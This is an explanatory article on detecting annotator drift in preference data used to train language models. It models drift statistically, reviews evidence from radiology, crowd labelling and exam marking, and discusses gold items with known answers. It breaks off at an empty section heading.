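# Detecting annotator drift in preference-data pipelines

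## What is annotator drift, and what can be mistaken for it?

Annotator drift is a systematic change over time in how an annotator judges the same material. Annotators are people who read an AI system's outputs and rate or compare them. Developers of language models use these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the responses people prefer. Most of the judgments are preference comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Collecting them can take weeks or months. In that time, annotators may tire, learn the job, or expect more of the responses as the models improve, and their labels may change as a result.

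That definition is limited to "the same material". Labels also change when the responses, prompts, instructions or staff change, and in a working pipeline several of these tend to change at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data, but its gloss, "Labels change over time", would cover all of these cases.

### From comparisons to a reward model

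Many developers buy their comparisons from a vendor. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. Developers also want the responses to come from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model has its own patterns of output. So whenever the model improves, annotators are given different responses to compare.

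The published campaigns follow this plan. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) divides its data into three tranches, the last of which came from models that were replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. These campaigns are some years old, and newer ones are hard to inspect from outside. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the collection methods.

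From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%. Conversely, if annotators choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is the log-odds of that share, ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). When A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B, so a run of unexpected labels shifts the scores towards those labels.

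The formula has no term for who judged or when, so a comparison from the first week counts the same as one from the last, and the reward model fits a blend of the standards annotators used over that time. Suppose annotators once split evenly over a certain kind of pair, and the pooled share for one side has since risen to 53%. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that the fitted reward gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. That hardly matters for one pair, but across a whole class of prompts it gives one style of response a steady bonus, which the next training stage can enlarge. At that stage's theoretical optimum, the odds of the favoured response rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the factor is about 3.3. Kopteva and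 Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis about stressed annotators, with illustrative numbers, and have not measured such a shift in any dataset.

How long an old standard keeps affecting training depends on how the developer uses old batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

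### What can change in an annotator

To say what has drifted, the formula needs terms for the person and the date. Write the log-odds that annotator r prefers response A in comparison i at time t as

a_rt·q_i + b_rt·x_i + c_rt·s_i

Here q_i is the quality gap, A's quality minus B's as judged by the guidelines. x_i is the difference between A and B in some feature that the guidelines do not reward, such as length, and s_i is +1 if A appeared first on the screen and −1 if it appeared second. The coefficient a is the annotator's discrimination, or how strongly their choices follow the quality gap. b measures how much the annotator values the extra feature, and c measures position bias. For an ideal annotator, b and c are zero, and if a is also 1, the expression reduces to plain Bradley-Terry. Statisticians have long allowed for order effects in paired comparisons. *The existence of maximum likelihood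 estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits Davidson and Beaver with a joint treatment of order and ties in 1977.

Take a pair in which A is better by one unit, shorter by one unit, and second on the screen.

| Annotator | Log-odds for A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| a falls to 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| b rises to 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| c rises to 0.4 | 0.6 | 65% |

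All three changes reduce A's share of the votes, so we need other pairs to tell which of them happened. If the better response is also the longer one, the same rise in b increases its chance of winning to 83%. If A appears first, the rise in c increases its chance to 80%. A fall in a moves every response's chance towards 50%, whatever the length or order. Drift in c therefore has little effect on average if a platform shuffles the order of responses, with the better response winning 72% of the time instead of 73%. The platform has no comparable protection against drift in b, because length is part of the response itself.

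Many interfaces also allow a tie. A common way to model ties, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, adds a threshold τ. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) interprets a tie as the judge finding the difference between A and B too small to notice. In the form that *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses, the chance of choosing A is σ(d − τ) and the chance of choosing B is σ(−d − τ), where d is the total log-odds from the expression above. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When d = 1 and τ = 0.5, the chances are 62% for A, 18% for B and 20% for a tie.

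The threshold can drift like the other coefficients, and this can affect developers even if they discard ties. In the example, A wins 77% of the decisive votes, but would win 73% if the annotator never called a tie. So when an annotator grows more reluctant to choose, the remaining labels look more confident. Under the alternative model that Davidson published in 1970, A would still win 73% of the decisive votes. Which model describes real annotators is an empirical question. It matters in practice because Anthropic's researchers, for example, kept only comparisons in which the worker's stated preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale.

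### Why severity cancels

In essay marking, the classic form of drift is a change in severity, which is how harshly a marker scores, all else equal. An examiner who marks harder on Friday than on Monday is unfair to Friday's candidates. In a paired comparison the same change has no effect. Let the annotator's private score for each response be its quality Q minus a severity h_rt. The choice depends on the difference:

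(Q_A − h_rt) − (Q_B − h_rt) = Q_A − Q_B

If an annotator takes a point off every score, a 6 for response A and a 4 for response B become a 5 and a 3, and A still wins by two. The coefficients a, b and c don't cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, because a multiplies the difference and b and c add to it.

Severity cancels only if one person judges both responses at the same time and with equal harshness. An annotator who becomes harsher only towards long answers has changed b. Severity also affects the data when a developer builds pairs from separate ratings. Lambert describes datasets that pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. If a strict annotator gives a 4 to a response worth 6, and a fair annotator gives a 5 to a response worth 5, the data will record the worse response as the preferred one.

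### Kinds of drift

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) defines drift for systems that pass some decisions to a human expert. Under this definition, the probability that the expert gives a certain answer to an input changes over time, while the probability that the answer is right stays the same because the task is fixed. The second condition fits preference data less well, since many comparisons have no right answer, and the chosen response, as Lambert notes, is often only better than the alternative. For preferences, a fixed task therefore has to mean the same prompt, pair of responses and guidelines.

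Individual drift affects one annotator, or a few, who move away from the rest. The harm depends on their share of the work, which can be large. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when Anthropic's researchers reviewed their workforce, an average of about 4% each. If one of them moves from choosing the longer of two equally good responses half the time to choosing it 65% of the time, the pooled share rises to 50.6% and the fitted gap to about 0.02. Shared drift moves all annotators in the same direction. If the whole workforce makes that change, the pooled share rises to 65% and the gap to 0.62. A check on agreement can miss shared drift because the annotators still agree with one another.

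Annotators can drift in the same direction without influencing each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that individual shifts average out only if they centre on a stable preference. If tiredness makes most people favour the easier read, the bias remains even when each person tires independently. Shared working conditions add a different problem by making annotators in the same group correlated. In their illustration, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. This correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't change it.

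Drift can also be gradual or abrupt. A rise in b of 0.05 a week adds up to 0.6 after twelve weeks, although neighbouring weeks look similar. An abrupt change, for instance after a team meeting, appears as a step in the record, which gives investigators a date to look into. Some drift reverses. Mou and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose performance declines through the morning and recovers after lunch. Comparing daily averages would hide this pattern.

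Random inconsistency can be mistaken for drift. When an annotator drifts, their later answers repeatedly differ from their earlier ones in the same way, whereas random inconsistency has no direction over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged identical pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random inconsistency alone could produce that rate. Ignoring ties, someone with a fixed 80% chance of choosing one particular response in each pair would give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports similar inconsistency in PRISM, a public dataset of preference scores, where the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated.

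Not all drift is harmful. *Llama 2* notes that annotators worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the task, and Anthropic's researchers expected that the quality of their workers "probably improved as the project went on". If practice improves annotators' judgment, a rises, and b may shrink as they stop mistaking length for substance. The early labels are then the suspect ones, and returning everyone to the first week's standard would make the data worse. To tell whether a change is decay or learning, the developer needs an outside standard of quality.

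### Four changes that imitate drift

Newer models produce pairs of responses that are closer in quality, which can look like annotator drift. Over the Llama 2 campaign, the share of comparisons that annotators marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta's researchers attributed this to improvements in the models supplying the responses. That is plausible, but tiring annotators would produce the same trend. The two explanations are hard to separate because the probability of choosing the better response depends only on the product of the annotator's discrimination, a, and the quality gap, q. An annotator with a = 1 facing a gap of 0.5 chooses the better response 62% of the time, and so does one with a = 0.5 facing a gap of 1. More comparisons of the same kind will not help, because any fall in everyone's discrimination has exactly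 the same effect on these probabilities as some narrowing of the gaps.

The mix of prompts changes too, often by design. Meta asked its annotators to start with relatively simple prompts and move to complex ones. Anthropic's first tranche had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, in which workers had to pick the *more* harmful response. The last tranche had no harmlessness comparisons. A statistic pooled over such tranches can change a lot even if every annotator's preferences stay the same. Suppose people choose the longer response in 70% of comparisons on advice and 50% of those on code. If code grows from 20% to 60% of the comparisons, and advice makes up the rest, the overall share falls from 66% to 58%, which looks like a weakening preference for longer responses.

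A change in the guidelines can also be mistaken for annotator drift. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's labelling instructions evolved during the project. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions faithfully would reverse some verdicts on identical pairs. Such a change alters the definition of quality, and therefore q itself, for every annotator at once. From the labels alone, it looks like abrupt shared drift. It can also cause real drift if some annotators keep applying the old rules for a while.

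Staff turnover can look like drift even when no individual annotator changes. If annotators with a discrimination of 1 leave and newcomers with 0.6 replace them, the average falls. Meta kept adding annotators throughout the Llama 2 campaign, and Anthropic's researchers warn that they did not hold their workforce fixed either. In one comparison, their models' Elo scores, which are ratings computed from win rates as in chess, were closer together than in an earlier experiment. The researchers thought a changed sampling setting was the main reason, but they allowed that the group of workers might have changed, or that the workers' expectations might have risen after weeks with better models. Only the last of these would be drift, and the researchers could not tell from the scores which explanation was right.

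### What to record

A developer can tell many of these cases apart afterwards if each label is stored with a record of the conditions under which the annotator gave it.

| What changed | What it does in the notation | Record to keep | Comparison to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Shrinks q | Model version behind each response | The same pairing of versions, early and late |
| Prompts | Changes the spread of q and x | Prompt category and source | Early and late within one category |
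| Guidelines | Redefines q | Guideline version in force | Early and late under one version |
| Staff | Changes the average of a, b and c across people | Annotator ID | Only people who worked in both periods |

Each label also needs a timestamp, preferably to the minute, because a batch date hides changes within a session. The log should also record the order of the two responses on the screen, which is needed to estimate c. Of these fields, the annotator ID is most often missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably include rater IDs. Without IDs, an analyst can still look for jumps over time and for changes confined to certain topics, but cannot tell whether an annotator's judgments changed or the workforce did.

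Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count stable label distributions, after controlling for prompt topic, model version and rubric changes, as evidence against their hypothesis. This is a sensible test for drift of any cause, but it works only where the conditions overlap in time. If a new model and new guidelines both arrive on the first Monday of each month, then date, model version and guideline version change together, and no regression can separate their effects. In the last phase of collection, Anthropic often had several models in its interface at once, which gives some overlap. A developer can create more by continuing to show annotators an older model's responses after its successor arrives.

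## How much do annotators' judgments change, and what do preference datasets show?

Few preference datasets record who made each judgment and when, so most of what researchers know about the size of drift comes from image labelling, radiology, exam marking and classroom observation, where people judge similar material for hours or years, often against a known standard. In several studies of this work, the average judgment hardly changes, but a few people's judgments change a great deal. In others, most people's judgments seem to change.

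### Within a session

CIFAR-10H is a public set of human labels for 10,000 small photographs, each in one of ten categories, such as cat or truck. Each of 2,571 crowd workers labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in, and the raw data record the order of their answers. Mou and colleagues used that order to compare each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images and the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for eighteen workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks by scoring at least 75%.

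The eighteen workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten points are 0.7% of the 2,571. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 94.9%, the average in the data, chance would produce about one such fall. But the scores of less accurate workers vary more. Someone with a steady accuracy of 80% would fall by more than ten points about 3% of the time, so a few of the eighteen may have been unlucky. Mou and colleagues do not report how many workers improved by more than ten points, which would have helped to settle whether there were more falls than chance would produce.

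The individual records are more convincing than the count. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, close to guessing among ten categories, and then recovered completely. A third improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the declines.

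The worker with the brief lapse passed nine of the ten attention checks. At 15% accuracy, about 17 of 20 images are labeled wrong, which is enough to produce a ten-point fall between halves even if the other 180 answers are correct. Comparing halves therefore cannot distinguish a short lapse from a lasting decline.

Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study as evidence of larger swings. *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) analysed workshops in which 197 radiologists read test sets where a third of the cases were malignant. Specificity, the share of normal cases correctly identified as normal, was 82.7% between 8 and 10 am, 71.7% between 10 am and noon, 81.4% in the mid-afternoon and 74.0% after 4 pm. Time of day had no significant effect on how many cancers the radiologists located, or on a measure that combines missed cancers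 and false alarms.

The study's design cannot show that fatigue caused the eleven-point drop before lunch. The conference paper *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi et al., 2020) describes its data as 197 reading assessments, which suggests one per radiologist. If so, different radiologists read at nine and at eleven. The analysis adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also tested three outcomes, and the p-value for specificity, 0.027, is above the 0.017 threshold that a standard correction for three tests requires.

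Routine screening gives better evidence because the same radiologists read thousands of images. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches?*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. They defined a batch as a run of readings with no break of 15 minutes or more, and adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. As a batch went on, the radiologists caught slightly fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

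Signal detection theory can separate two explanations for this pattern. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A reader's ability to tell cancer from normal tissue is z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), where sensitivity is the share of cancers caught. The reader's threshold, or reluctance to call an image suspicious, is ½ × (z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)). The last two columns below apply these formulas to the adjusted estimates that Backmann and colleagues report.

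| Position in batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

On this reading, the radiologists became more reluctant to flag an image, but not noticeably worse at telling the images apart. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal images may lower a radiologist's expectation of finding cancer. Median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the tenth image to 23 seconds at the 150th, but the researchers attribute only 17% of the effect on cancers caught to reading time.

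Other radiology results are mixed. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a clinical study in which the odds of calling a woman back rose with every hour of the day. That agrees with the workshops but is the opposite of the trend within Norwegian batches. Both trends could be real, since a radiologist may start a new batch late in the day. For fractures, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports no significant difference in performance by day or time of day.

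Even where a daily pattern exists, it can be too small to matter. Mou and colleagues took one from Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), who compared 117,402 reports by radiology residents with the versions senior staff had reviewed. The similarity fell over the workday, with a partial recovery around midday. But when Mou and colleagues rescaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, it was too weak to change which cases their system should pass to the human, so they amplified it before running their experiment.

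### Over months and years

The largest long-run study found very little decline in accuracy. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed thousands of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, as the workers annotated images for a dataset. Some described images over nine months. Others spent three months writing questions and answers about images, or checking whether such answers were correct. The researchers compared the starting and ending accuracy of everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks.

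| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average individual change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The last column shows that individuals changed more than the averages did, although part of that change is measurement noise. Among workers who completed at least 200 question-and-answer tasks, average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted accuracy over their final tenth with a typical error of 3.4 points. Predicting the overall average for every worker gave an error of 6.9 points.

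Hata and colleagues measured speed and repetition as well as accuracy. Workers who checked answers became about 25% faster. Descriptions and questions became more repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. By the researchers' definition, about 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions ended up doing the minimum, writing stock phrases that were true of almost any image. Their answers remained correct, so they would have passed a check on accuracy alone.

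Exam marking seems less stable over time. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) follows a large group of markers of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014, using one measure of severity and two of consistency. The results suggest that individual markers were not stable from year to year, which makes it hard to predict how someone will mark from their past marking.

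Even so, unstable individual judgments may not change the final results much. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises an analysis of a multi-state American test between 2016 and 2018. The researchers measured how severely markers scored by using responses that experts had already scored. They found small drifts in mixed directions, which added up to less than one scaled-score point. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and has an interest in reporting stability, but a large organisation that trains and monitors its markers could plausibly keep drift that low.

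The clearest case of sustained change comes from classroom observation. Observers watch a lesson and score qualities such as the teacher's support for students, which takes more judgment than naming the object in a photograph. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) analysed scores for 458 middle-school teachers over two years and modelled changes in teaching separately from changes in the observers. Teaching quality changed little, but the observers' severity changed a great deal in their first days of work and kept changing for nearly two years. The estimated differences between observers also grew over the study. Still, these trends contributed only modestly to the variation in scores compared with the overall differences between observers and their errors on particular lessons.

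By contrast, *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports almost no drift among 315 clinical practitioners who scored how well children were functioning. Their total scores had an average correlation of 0.990 with the reference scores at first certification, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. Some subscales changed more. The correlation for behaviour, for example, fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after one year and then recovered to 0.945. Only 193 practitioners had usable scores in the third year, and all the scores came from certification exercises, where people have reason to be more careful than usual.

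### Why the findings conflict

Scoring a lesson or grading an essay requires remembering what a middling performance looks like, and recent examples can shift that memory. Labeling a truck in an image depends less on a remembered standard. This difference would explain why the image workers held steady while the classroom observers diverged, although the studies also differ in pay, training and length.

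Researchers also used different measures, some of which cannot detect certain kinds of drift. The clinical study relied on correlation, which stays the same if a practitioner adds one point to every score, so its figures would not have changed if all the practitioners had become harsher by the same amount. Hata and colleagues judged the descriptions and the question-and-answer pairs by a majority vote of other workers, so a change in the whole crowd's standard would have changed the measure too. They tested for this by having three new workers vote again on 15,000 items after six months, and 99.3% of the majority decisions stayed the same. This is good evidence that newcomers applied the same standard, but it does not show what the long-serving workers would have said about items they had judged months before.

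Selection probably explains part of the stability in crowd work. All the workers that Hata and colleagues studied had an approval rating of at least 95% before they began. The analysis included only those who completed at least 100 tasks, which was about a quarter of the workers who described images and only 5% of those who checked answers. The averages therefore leave out workers whose work got worse and who quit before reaching 100 tasks, though they include those who quit later.

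Hata and colleagues tested how 1,134 workers responded to an accuracy standard. Some needed 96% on known items to have their work accepted, while others needed only 70%, and half of the workers in each group could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. The threshold had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

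Pay and working conditions affect whether people can leave in this way. Hata and colleagues contrast crowd workers, who may stop when they are bored or tired, with Air Force personnel, whose performance deteriorated over long mandatory shifts. Paid preference annotators may be somewhere in between. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that vendors plan their labour weeks or months ahead. An annotator with a weekly quota is less free to stop than someone choosing tasks on a marketplace. Findings from people who could leave at will may therefore understate drift among people expected to finish a contract.

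Hata and colleagues conclude that a developer who has identified good workers can reduce the number of known-answer checks, because quality does not vary. This conclusion is stronger than their data support. If 7% of workers eventually do only the minimum, a workforce of 20 would contain one or two of them, and their first five tasks might look good. In a campaign like Anthropic's, each could supply about 4% of the labels.

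The findings are more consistent for the start of the work. Casabianca and colleagues found the fastest changes in the observers' first days, and Hata and colleagues describe a brief learning curve over a worker's first few tasks. This supports treating a vendor's first deliveries as calibration and makes the first week a poor baseline for measuring later drift.

### What public preference datasets record

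The analysis of CIFAR-10H needed each worker's identity, the order of their answers and the correct label for each image. Preference datasets rarely provide all three. The public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons contains the chosen and rejected texts, sorted by tranche, but no worker IDs or dates, so an analyst can compare tranches but cannot track individual annotators. The 2023 release of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, includes a timestamp and an anonymised user ID for each vote. But visitors write their own prompts, so the data do not include planned repeats of the same comparison, and a change in someone's votes may reflect different prompts or newer models.

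PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings, identify annotators well enough for researchers to study individual consistency. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise alone would be unlikely to cause shifts that large, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The removed annotators may instead have used the scale differently or held different views from those who remained.

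Ghafouri and colleagues compared different groups of people, not the same people at different dates, so they did not measure drift. Their results do suggest that if some annotators become less consistent during a campaign, they may shift the average in one direction. Adding more labels from the same people would not remove that shift.

Ghafouri and colleagues also list what a dataset must contain before anyone can test whether its labels are valid. Testing stability over time requires items repeated across sessions. Other tests require the same question in different wordings, a randomised order of presentation, and enough items per annotator to compare how people understand a criterion such as "helpful". Developers have to plan for most of this before collection starts. They can restore a missing timestamp from server logs, but they cannot have an annotator repeat a comparison on a past date.

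Newer releases have not filled the gap. Lambert names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, both from NVIDIA, as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models, though he does not count them as fully open. Many teams avoid the problem by using feedback from AI systems. The balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders cannot tell how much annotator drift would affect a current model.

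### What developers report about monitoring

The older published accounts describe checks for selecting annotators better than checks for how annotators change after they start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a screening test that OpenAI used to select annotators. Meta's researchers tracked, for each batch of the Llama 2 campaign, how often annotators called the difference between two responses negligible, and Anthropic's researchers reviewed how much each worker had contributed. None of the three papers reports how often the same person gave the same verdict on the same pair at the beginning and end of a campaign.

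Describing more recent practice, Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. In the contracts he describes, the buyer hopes that the new data will be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. This is a sensible commercial test, but it is weak for detecting drift, because a model can improve with more data even as the annotators get worse, or stall because of a training fault when the labels are fine. Developers may well run closer checks internally, but no one has published a drift rate from a commercial preference campaign that another developer could use for planning.

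### From images and essays to preference comparisons

Much of the drift in marking, and apparently in Norwegian mammography, is a change in severity or in the threshold for flagging something. Such changes should mostly cancel out when annotators compare responses side by side. The findings apply more directly when annotators judge one response at a time, such as by rating its quality or labeling it harmful. They may also apply to strength-of-preference labels, since "significantly better" and "negligibly better" depend on a threshold that can move.

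Lapses of attention carry over to preference data too, but they are harder to see there. If an annotator answered 20 of 100 items at random on CIFAR-10H, where average accuracy is about 95%, their score would fall to about 78%. In preference comparisons where annotators normally choose the better response 73% of the time, the same lapse would reduce that rate only to about 68%. That drop is about as large as the standard error for 100 comparisons, so the lapse would be hard to detect from a single session. The 0.7% of workers in CIFAR-10H is therefore a poor guide to how often preference annotators lapse, and a developer who looked only for large falls in accuracy would miss some lapses.

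No comparable study measures whether annotators come to put more weight on length, tone or formatting over time, which is the change most likely to bias a reward model. The nearest evidence is from Hata and colleagues, who found that workers settled into repetitive writing that still counted as correct. A preference annotator could similarly settle into choosing the longer response. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, that annotator would be right 70% of the time, against 73% for a careful annotator in the example above. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see a drop of three percentage points, even though the annotator was now judging only length.

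## What do items with known answers detect?

To track accuracy, a developer needs comparisons whose correct answers are set in advance, which annotation teams call gold items. The developer mixes these into normal work and counts how often each annotator gets them right. An annotator's score does not depend on how colleagues answered, so it can fall even when all the annotators change in the same way. How far it falls depends on how the developer built the items. The easiest gold items to make are good for detecting lost attention but almost useless for detecting a growing preference for long answers.

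### Building, hiding and scoring

Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a gold system that the medical AI company Qure.ai built for three annotators. The annotators transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them into English and extract facts such as the diseases mentioned. Khan's team chose not to rely on agreement between annotators, because all three could mishear a word in the same way and still agree.

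A call becomes gold once trusted people, such as doctors or the most senior annotator, have transcribed it, translated it and extracted its facts. The pool grows as they work, without anyone maintaining a list. Each batch of 30 calls contains three gold ones, which look the same as the rest. When a gold call enters a batch, the system saves a copy of the trusted answer and scores the annotator against that copy, so past scores don't change if a doctor later corrects a typo. The system compares transcripts by character, translations by meaning and extracted facts field by field, then averages the three results. The pass marks are 85% for transcripts and 90% for the other two parts. Khan calls these marks educated guesses.

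Preference gold is simpler to score, because each answer is right or wrong once the developer has decided how to treat ties. The averaging period matters more for detecting drift. Qure.ai keeps a running average for each annotator, which reacts slowly. If someone averages 95% over 40 batches and 80% over the next ten, the running average is still 92%. A separate score for each fortnight would show the fall. Qure.ai's annotators can take at most two batches a day, so an annotator who always took two would answer 60 gold items in ten working days. Gold items should also be placed at random in the queue, because an annotator can lapse between checks. Half of the CIFAR-10H workers with large falls in accuracy had passed their checks.

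### Finding comparisons with a correct answer

Unlike a transcription task, a preference pair often has no wrong answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two long, competent answers to a question about the history of the bed, where reasonable people could choose either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports pairs in which the user asked something vague and both responses were requests for clarification, worded differently. If careful annotators split evenly on a pair, a careless one who guesses will do just as well. In the notation used earlier, q is zero, so a·q is zero whatever the value of a.

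Liu and colleagues therefore recommend gold items that have a near-certain answer but otherwise look like ordinary work. To find them, a trained reward model estimates the probability p that people would prefer one response, and the developer takes the pairs with the largest |p − ½|, ideally with experts filtering the result. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But a reward model's certainty also reflects anything it has learned about style. If it gives longer responses higher scores, it will be most certain about pairs in which the better response is also longer, and an annotator who judged by length alone would label those pairs correctly.

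Liu and colleagues tested whether gold should look ordinary. They recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each annotator made nine safety comparisons, two of them gold, and earned a bonus only for answering both gold comparisons correctly. Half of the annotators saw ordinary-looking gold, and the others saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

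| Type of gold | Accuracy on the other seven comparisons, both gold items right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one gold item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap is 11 points for ordinary-looking gold and 7 for instructed gold. With 45 annotators per group and seven comparisons each, chance could easily produce the difference between these gaps. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether gold predicts how people judge close pairs.

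### Damaged responses, verifiable errors and expert consensus

The easiest way to create an item with a known answer is to damage a response. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators compared pairs of translations. The researchers shuffled the words of one option in 16 sentences and five documents per set, leaving a tenth of the words in place at the beginning and end so that a glance at the opening might not reveal the damage. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), degraded translations and exact repeats make up about a fifth of each task.

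A correct answer on a damaged item shows that the annotator read the text, but little else. Scores on these items are often close to perfect. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports over 97% accuracy on items written to deserve low ratings, although the researchers had removed annotators who failed repeatedly. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gets similar information from undamaged pairs. Annotators say which of two responses places an advertisement earlier and submit the advertisement's text, which the researchers compare with the original.

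A verifiable error is harder to spot. To build the chat section of *RM-Bench* (2024), a test set for reward models, researchers had GPT-4o write good answers and then used a language model to insert factual errors. People confirmed that each original was accurate and each altered version was wrong. Only 183 of 519 prompts remained after this process. Gold items like these test whether an annotator notices a false statement, which takes knowledge and checking as well as attention. The scores may also depend on the annotator's tools. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use search engines and other language models, and in such a workflow a new chatbot could raise the gold score even if the person's own judgment stayed the same.

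Qualities such as tone have no answer to look up, so the developer has to ask experts. *Play Favorites* had a separate expert team rate items three times and counted any rating from the lowest to the highest of the three as accurate. This is fair to annotators who reasonably disagree, but it can miss drift. If the experts gave 3, 4 and 5, an annotator could move from 5 to 3 over a campaign and be counted as accurate throughout. For comparisons, a developer can keep only the pairs on which every expert agrees. The score then measures how closely an annotator matches those experts, including their tastes. If the experts prefer long answers, an annotator who shares that preference will score better.

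### Why easy gold misses a preference for length

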